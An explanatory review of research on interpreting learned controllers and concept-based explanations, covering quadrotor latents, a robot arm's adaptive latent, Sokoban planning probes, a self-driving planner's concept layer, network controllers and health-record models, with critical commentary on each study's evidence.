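Many adaptive robots summarise their circumstances without names or clusters. Kumar, Fu and colleagues popularised this approach in 2021 with *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*. They trained a walking robot in simulation under varying conditions, such as load and ground friction. An encoder compressed the true conditions into a short latent, and the policy learned to act on it. A second encoder then learned to estimate the same latent from the robot's recent states and actions. Of the two encoders, the real robot needs only the second, so it can adapt without measurements of friction or load.

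Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, investigated what such a latent reveals about a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their policy receives motion-sensor readings and the desired thrust and rotation, and sets the motor speeds 500 times a second. Its latent contains 8 numbers. The simulated vehicles differ in 19 physical parameters:

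- mass, arm length, maximum rotor speed and the motors' response time
- the propellers' thrust and torque coefficients
- three moments of inertia, which measure resistance to rotation
- three drag coefficients
- the effectiveness of each of the four motors
- three outside torques

Many vehicles can share one latent because different physical parameters can produce the same motion, which is called structural non-identifiability. For example, if the mass, moments of inertia, drag, outside torques and both propeller coefficients all double, every force and torque doubles, but so does the vehicle's resistance to them. The vehicle therefore responds to the same motor speeds exactly as before. A policy that flies one of these vehicles well also flies the other well, so it can control both without distinguishing them.

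A network that predicts one set of parameters from the latent will tend towards an average of the vehicles that fit the latent, and this average may not fit it. For example, a rotor's maximum thrust is proportional to k·Ω², where k is the thrust coefficient and Ω is the maximum speed. If the latent determines only that k·Ω² = 4, in some unit, then k = 1 with Ω = 2 fits, and so does k = 4 with Ω = 1. Their average, k = 2.5 with Ω = 1.5, gives about 5.6 instead of 4.

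Zhang and colleagues therefore decode each latent z into a whole distribution of vehicles, using a technique called flow matching. They collected 20,000 pairs of parameters and latents from the trained controller. Training the decoder then takes three steps:

1. Draw a list of random numbers θ₀ and take the real parameters θ₁ of one vehicle.
2. Mix them in proportion to a number τ between 0 and 1, and add a little noise: θ_τ = (1 − τ)·θ₀ + τ·θ₁.
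3. Train a network v to predict the direction from the random list to the real vehicle, by minimising ‖v(θ_τ, τ, z) − (θ₁ − θ₀)‖².

Decoding a latent starts from a new random list and follows the predicted direction in 50 small steps. Different starting lists lead to different vehicles, which together approximate the range of vehicles that fit the latent.

### Do the decoded vehicles explain the flights?

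As a check, Zhang and colleagues put the decoded parameters into a textbook controller and compared its motor commands with those of the neural policy on recorded flights of a real quadrotor. On a fast figure-of-eight course, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.08 for a network that predicted a single set of parameters. In another flight, they attached a 100-gram weight off-centre while the drone hovered. The latent shifted abruptly, and the corresponding correlations were 0.81 and 0.61.

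These results support decoding a distribution, but they don't show that the decoded masses or drag coefficients are correct, since vehicles with different parameters can require the same commands. The researchers had measured the drone's real parameters, but they report the textbook controller's performance only with random errors of up to 50% added to them. Reporting its performance with the measured values unchanged would have shown how much of the agreement is due to the latent.

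The decoded vehicles can also help tune a second controller, which turns the planned route into commands for the neural policy. Ten times a second, a tuner tries different settings for this controller by simulating the policy on a sample of decoded vehicles, and keeps the best. The table gives typical errors in position and heading. "Standard vehicles" refers to the same tuner using the drone's nominal parameters, varied by up to 20%.

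| | Hand-tuned settings | Tuner with standard vehicles | Tuner with decoded vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal motors | 0.198 m, 4.7° | – | 0.218 m, 4.9° |
| Simulation, slow motors | 0.705 m, 14.3° | 0.584 m, 13.8° | 0.546 m, 7.9° |
| Real drone, 15-second laps | 0.046 m, 1.2° | – | 0.025 m, 1.3° |
| Real drone, 10-second laps | 0.060 m, 1.3° | – | 0.038 m, 1.3° |
| Real drone, 7.5-second laps | 0.110 m, 1.4° | – | 0.129 m, 1.4° |

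With normal motors, decoding did not beat careful hand tuning. It did reduce the position error from the 0.330 metres of the default settings, where the tuner started, but those settings had a heading error of only 2.7°. On the real drone, decoding reduced the average position error on the slower laps and increased it on the fastest, but it reduced the largest error at every speed.

Decoding helped most clearly with slow motors, where it reduced the position error by 23% and the heading error by 45% compared with the hand-tuned settings. Tuning on standard vehicles achieved about three quarters of the position improvement, and the remaining difference is small compared with the variation between flights. Nearly all of the heading improvement required the decoded vehicles, so the latent probably did carry useful information about the slower motors.

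Zhang and colleagues also used the decoded vehicles to predict how far gusts would push a simulated drone off course. The predicted sideways errors closely matched the true ones for random forces of three strengths. This is a harder test than matching motor commands, because a given force moves a heavy drone less than a light one. The sideways predictions were fairly narrow, so the latent and the range of training vehicles together must constrain the mass to some extent. The vertical predictions were worse, with too wide a spread and a shifted centre.

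The training loss included a term for reconstructing the 19 parameters from the latent, which rewarded keeping physical information that the policy might not have needed. These results therefore don't show that learning to fly is enough to produce a latent with physical content. Training without that term would show how much of this information the latent would still contain.

### A centre of mass that emerges from failed attempts

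Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, studied a robot arm whose latent receives no labels for the physical quantity of interest. In one task, the arm has to lift an unevenly weighted bar. The centre of mass is not visible, but the bar tilts if the arm grips it in the wrong place, and the tilt shows which way to move.

The method, SCOUT, gives the same latent q to the policy and to a network f that predicts the outcome of each action. After every failed attempt, SCOUT changes q to make the past outcomes less surprising:

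L(q) = average of ‖f(q, a, o) − E(o′)‖²
q ← q − α·∇L(q)

Here o and a are the observation and action, E(o′) is an encoding of what happened, and α sets the size of the change. All the network weights stay fixed while q changes. During training, the researchers adjust the weights so that these changes to q also lead the policy to better actions.

A probe trained on q predicted the bar's centre of mass with an R² of 0.982 for lifting and 0.965 for pushing. On a real robot, q started every trial at the same value, so a linear probe's first estimate was always the same. As the robot made more attempts, the estimates for different trials separated and moved towards the true positions. Adapting q reduced the average number of attempts from 3.3 to 2.2 for lifting and from 5.6 to 2.9 for pushing.

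The R² scores are probably higher than they would be for an average attempt, because Li and colleagues probed only the latent behind each successful action and left out the trials that never succeeded. Since the policy acts on q, a successful action is more likely when q is accurate. The latent also generalised less well than one would expect from the scores. When training covered only three of five segments of the centre-of-mass range, lifting took 4.6 attempts on average in the two missing segments, compared with 2.3 in the others. A policy without adaptation, trained on the whole range, needed 5.0.

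Another experiment tests whether the policy uses the latent as its interpretation suggests. Some doors look the same when closed but open in different directions. Li and colleagues let SCOUT learn from three failed attempts on one door, then gave the resulting latent to the policy for a door with a different shape but the same opening direction. Of the policy's 100 most favoured actions, 91% had the right direction, compared with 89% when the latent came from the door itself and 26% without adaptation. The latent must therefore carry the opening direction in a form that does not depend on one door's shape. Li and colleagues do not report a similar test for the centre of mass. They could run one by giving the latent from a left-heavy bar to the policy for a right-heavy bar and checking whether the arm grips too far to the left.

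The bar's centre of mass is easier to recover than the quadrotor's mass, mainly because of the tasks rather than the networks. The arm has to grip the bar in a different place when the centre of mass moves, but two quadrotors of different mass can need identical motor commands.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

A controller may also represent what it is about to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for such plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a world model or a built-in search procedure.

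The researchers defined two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Linear probes could read both from the network's activations, often well before the moves took place. Mapped onto the board, the readings form a route for the player and for each box. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before its first move, and they appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from that time.

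A probe might predict the network's future moves just because the network is predictable, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether editing the activations changed its moves. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes' directions to make the activations represent the long route. The network then usually took the long route, and a similar edit changed the path along which it pushed a box. Since these tests measure the network's moves, they are good evidence that it acts on the plans.

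The method benefits from the network's layout because the activations form a grid that matches the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square and could change it there. The eight numbers in the quadrotor's latent have no such layout, and neither do the internal variables of most controllers.

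## Evidence from users and working systems

The Sokoban network acts on its plans, but seeing those plans might not help a person understand or manage the network better. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the people who work with a model, useful if it helps them predict what the model will do, and faithful if it describes what the model computes.

An explanation can be plausible and make correct predictions but still be false. Suppose a car always stops near cyclists, and its driver assumes that the planning software has noticed them. This explanation correctly predicts the next stop, but it is false if the software would have driven on and an emergency brake stopped the car. Something very similar happened in road tests of CW-Net, a method for explaining self-driving cars.

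### A concept layer inside a self-driving planner

A self-driving car's planner turns sensor data into a path for the car to follow. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, adds a concept bottleneck to a planner that engineers have already trained. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. As MIT News (2026) explains in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the module sits in the middle of the planner. It translates the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose the path. If g is the first part of the planner and f the last, the change is

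original planner: path = f(g(x))
with CW-Net: path = f_c(c(g(x)))

where c computes the concepts and f_c turns them into a path. The people in the car see the active concepts in real time.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each with several concept labels. MIT News does not say where the labels came from. At ten seconds per scene, labelling by hand would take about 180 working years, so programs probably assigned most of the labels. If so, "close to cyclist" means within a distance set by the program's rule, which may differ from what a driver considers close.

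Training also made CW-Net imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a post on Motional's website by one of the researchers, reports that CW-Net's driving performance on benchmarks differed from the original planner's by less than 1%.

Both accounts describe the explanations as causally faithful because the planner can act only on the concepts. This is an advantage over using a separate model to generate explanations afterwards. But the design guarantees only that the path depends on the concept values, not that the values mean what their names suggest. For instance, the value for "close to cyclist" could also carry information about a bend in the road. The rounding test described earlier could reveal such a leak.

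The explanations also come from the planner with CW-Net inside it, so they apply to the original planner only if both make the same decisions for the same reasons. Similar benchmark scores don't show this, because two planners can score equally well while making different mistakes.

### The cone and the cyclist

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver. MIT News describes tests on a private track, and Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. The researchers used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which probably had more faults to find than a current product.

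In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data and says the explanation helped the team fix the problem.

Removing the cone was a proper intervention, and it refuted the driver's theory without CW-Net. The evidence that the planner stopped for an imaginary vehicle is less direct. A planner restricted to a fixed list of concepts can only represent its reasons for stopping with those concepts. If it had reacted to something not on the list, such as an unusual road marking, "approaching stopped vehicle" might have been the closest concept available. The researchers could check this by setting that concept to "absent" and seeing whether the planner drives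 on, then varying the scene to find what activates the concept.

In the other test, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. The display showed that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and an emergency braking procedure stopped the car. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display. Follow-up analyses confirmed that the emergency procedure had stopped the car, which makes this the stronger of the two cases.

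It also shows a limit on what CW-Net can explain. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but here a system outside the planner triggered the braking. The driver had to infer this because the display showed no concept, and someone who assumed the display explained everything the car did could have missed it.

A few track situations cannot show how much such explanations help drivers in general, so the researchers also ran larger online studies. In these, non-experts predicted a car's behaviour in simulations based on real situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved the predictions, but doesn't give the size of the improvement or details of the comparison group. The studies measured usefulness directly, which is more informative than asking people whether an explanation convinces them. They don't show whether the explanations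 are faithful, because an explanation can improve predictions in common situations even if it gives the wrong reason.

### Explaining controllers of computer networks

By contrast, research on concept explanations for network controllers includes many measurements of the models but almost none of the users. *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied Gelato, a controller that chooses the picture quality of each short piece of a streamed video. Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) developed the method into *Agua* and also applied it to Aurora, which decides how fast a computer should send data over a shared network, and LUCID, which detects attacks that flood a server with traffic.

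Agua leaves the controller unchanged and trains a second model to imitate it:

1. A language model reads a survey article about the field and proposes concepts. A human operator can add, change or remove some.
2. For a sample of the controller's inputs, a language model describes each one in words.
3. A text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, measures how similar each description is to each concept. The similarity becomes a label: low, medium or high.
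4. A small network δ learns to predict these labels from the controller's activations h(x).
5. A linear layer learns to reproduce the controller's decision from the predicted labels: f′(x) = W·δ(h(x)) + b.

The weights W show how much each concept contributes to the imitated decision. Fidelity is the share of new inputs for which the imitation and the controller make the same decision. Patel and colleagues compared Agua with Trustee, which imitates a controller with a decision tree:

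| | Gelato | Aurora | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Example of a concept | Rapidly depleting buffer | Increasing packet loss | Protocol anomalies |
| Fidelity of Agua | 0.983 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Fidelity of the better Trustee tree | 0.949 | 0.235 | 0.991 |

High fidelity shows that an imitation makes the same decisions as the original controller, but it may make them for different reasons. For example, the earlier Pong agent followed the opponent's paddle. An imitation that followed the ball instead could have had almost perfect fidelity and still have given the wrong explanation. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that when several lines of reasoning lead to the same decision, such an explanation may not reflect the one the controller used.

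Leakage could also raise the fidelity. The network δ takes the controller's activations as input and outputs three graded numbers per concept, or 48 in total for Gelato. Fidelity was low with very few concepts and rose as the researchers added more. This would happen if the concepts captured the controller's reasons, but also if the extra numbers carried more information of any kind. Retraining Agua with shuffled concept labels would help separate the two explanations.

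### Faults found and repairs made

The most practical result was a fix for Aurora, a controller whose sending rate swung widely even when the network was stable. Agua's explanations showed "rapidly increasing latency" (delay) whenever Aurora cut its rate. Patel and colleagues concluded that Aurora had too little information about past delays, so they added average delay as an input, extended its history from 10 steps to 15, and retrained it. The retrained controller held a steady rate close to the network's capacity.

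The repair makes the diagnosis more credible but does not prove it, because the researchers also lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration during training. Either change might have steadied the controller. Retraining Aurora with only the new training settings would show whether the added information about delays mattered.

The concepts were also used to choose training data for Gelato. Concepts such as "volatile network throughput" became more common between 2021, when the original training data were collected, and June 2024. Retraining on the new recordings rich in these concepts gave viewers a better experience than retraining on all the new recordings, even after more than ten million training steps. The concepts were evidently useful for sorting the recordings, but a simple statistic, such as how much the connection speed varies, might have worked as well.

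In both papers, the operator who uses the explanations is hypothetical. The researchers asked the questions, read the explanations and made the repairs. Their work shows that experts in the method can use it to improve a controller, but not that network operators find the explanations plausible or can predict the controller's behavior better with them.

### Who supplies the concepts and labels

The language model's first list of concepts needed little change for LUCID, additions for Gelato, and both removals and adjustments for Aurora. Patel and colleagues require that a controller's inputs be enough to infer each concept. Yet two of LUCID's ten concepts concern geography, and a sender's location would be hard to infer from LUCID's inputs, which are low-level traffic statistics. Some of Gelato's concepts, such as "switch to higher quality after startup", partly describe the decision itself.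 Such concepts may raise fidelity without helping much to explain why the controller made that decision.

To check the language model's labels, the researchers described 16 of Gelato's inputs by hand. On average, their descriptions and the language model's shared just over 72% of their five strongest concepts. When the language model described the same input repeatedly, the overlap with its overall top five was above 80%. The human descriptions therefore differed from the language model's somewhat more than the language model's varied across repeated runs, though 16 inputs are too few for a precise comparison. Patel and colleagues suggest a larger study with operators.

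Random disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, but consistent ones do not. Patel and colleagues warn that consistent errors by the language model can lead to low fidelity. Some consistent errors, however, would not affect fidelity. If the labels for "increasing packet loss" and "decreasing packet loss" were swapped in every example, the linear layer would learn the opposite weights and the imitation would be as accurate as before, but every explanation that mentions packet loss would be wrong. A person would have to compare the labels with the actual traffic to discover the error.

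### Measuring what a list of concepts leaves out

High fidelity does not show that a list of concepts covers everything a controller represents. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, therefore measured how much of the variation in the internal representations lies along the concepts' directions:

κ = (variance along the concept directions) / (total variance)

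The scores were 13.3% for Gelato's concepts, 8.7% for Aurora's and 12.7% for LUCID's. These figures are low partly because the representations have 3,096 dimensions. On average, K random directions would capture K/3,096 of the variance, which is about 0.3% for Aurora's eight concepts. All three sets of concepts captured roughly 26 to 39 times as much variance as the same number of random directions would, so they match something prominent in the representations. Most of the variance lies outside the concepts, although much of it may not affect the decisions.

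Niedermayer and colleagues then discarded the smaller components of the variation and looked for the largest share of the variance that the concepts could cover almost completely. This share was about 76% for Aurora, which they call substantial completeness, and 58% to 64% for the other two, which they call moderate.

These higher scores provide little information about the concepts. Any two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, and almost any eight directions span an eight-dimensional space. Once the researchers reduce Aurora's representations to their eight largest components, eight random directions would also cover them completely. The score therefore depends mainly on the number of concepts and on how much variance the largest components contain. Running the same calculation with random directions would show this.

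It is also odd that three very different controllers all have 3,096 internal dimensions. The text-embedding model that Agua uses produces 3,072 numbers, so Niedermayer and colleagues may have analysed the written descriptions of the inputs instead of the controllers' activations. If so, even the first set of scores would not show what the controllers represent.

### Models of health records

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020), an early clinical study, separated several questions that a single fidelity score combines. It examined a recurrent network that uses hourly critical care records, with 70,770 possible features, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. A ranking of single features would be hard to use because a clinical state such as an infection affects many of them at once.

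For each concept, Mincu and colleagues selected patients who showed it and similar patients who did not, then trained a linear probe to obtain a concept activation vector v. They asked three questions:

- Does the network encode the concept? The probe has to do significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels.
- Is the concept appearing in this patient? The measure is how closely the recent change in the activations points along v.
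- Does the concept influence the prediction? The measure is the slope of the predicted risk h along v, or ∇h·v.

One test of the method used artificial series with known answers. Each of two concepts added a wave to five of the ten measured variables and determined one of two labels. When the network predicted the second label, only the second concept had influence scores clearly different from zero. This tests faithfulness, but it is an easy test because the two concepts affected separate variables and labels. In hospital patients, infection, medication and kidney injury often occur together.

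The influence score can also be small for a concept that matters a lot. The slope of a predicted probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. A concept that has pushed a patient's risk to 99% can therefore score about 25 times lower than the same concept in an uncertain case.

Mincu and colleagues defined the clinical concepts using rules based on clinical advice. To represent drug-related kidney damage, for example, they compared patients who developed kidney injury after taking a certain class of painkillers with patients who developed it without taking them. They note that the records do not show whether the drug caused the injury. They matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay and a few other characteristics, but the vector may still reflect another difference, such as why a patient needed painkillers. They also counted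 antibiotic use as a sign of bacterial infection, although doctors also prescribe antibiotics to prevent infection.

Mincu and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help clinicians. Yeo and colleagues later asked clinicians to rate the names given to their sparse autoencoder's features, but these ratings measure whether the names are plausible, not whether a doctor can tell when the model will be wrong.

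Research on medical images has involved clinicians more often. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found six studies of concept explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants in six hospitals, clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists gave poor ratings to explanations that only highlight parts of the image. In another study, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately when they used interactive concept explanations. That result measures the doctors' own decisions, which can improve even if the doctors are no better at predicting what the model will do. The interaction may also have helped, whatever the type of explanation.
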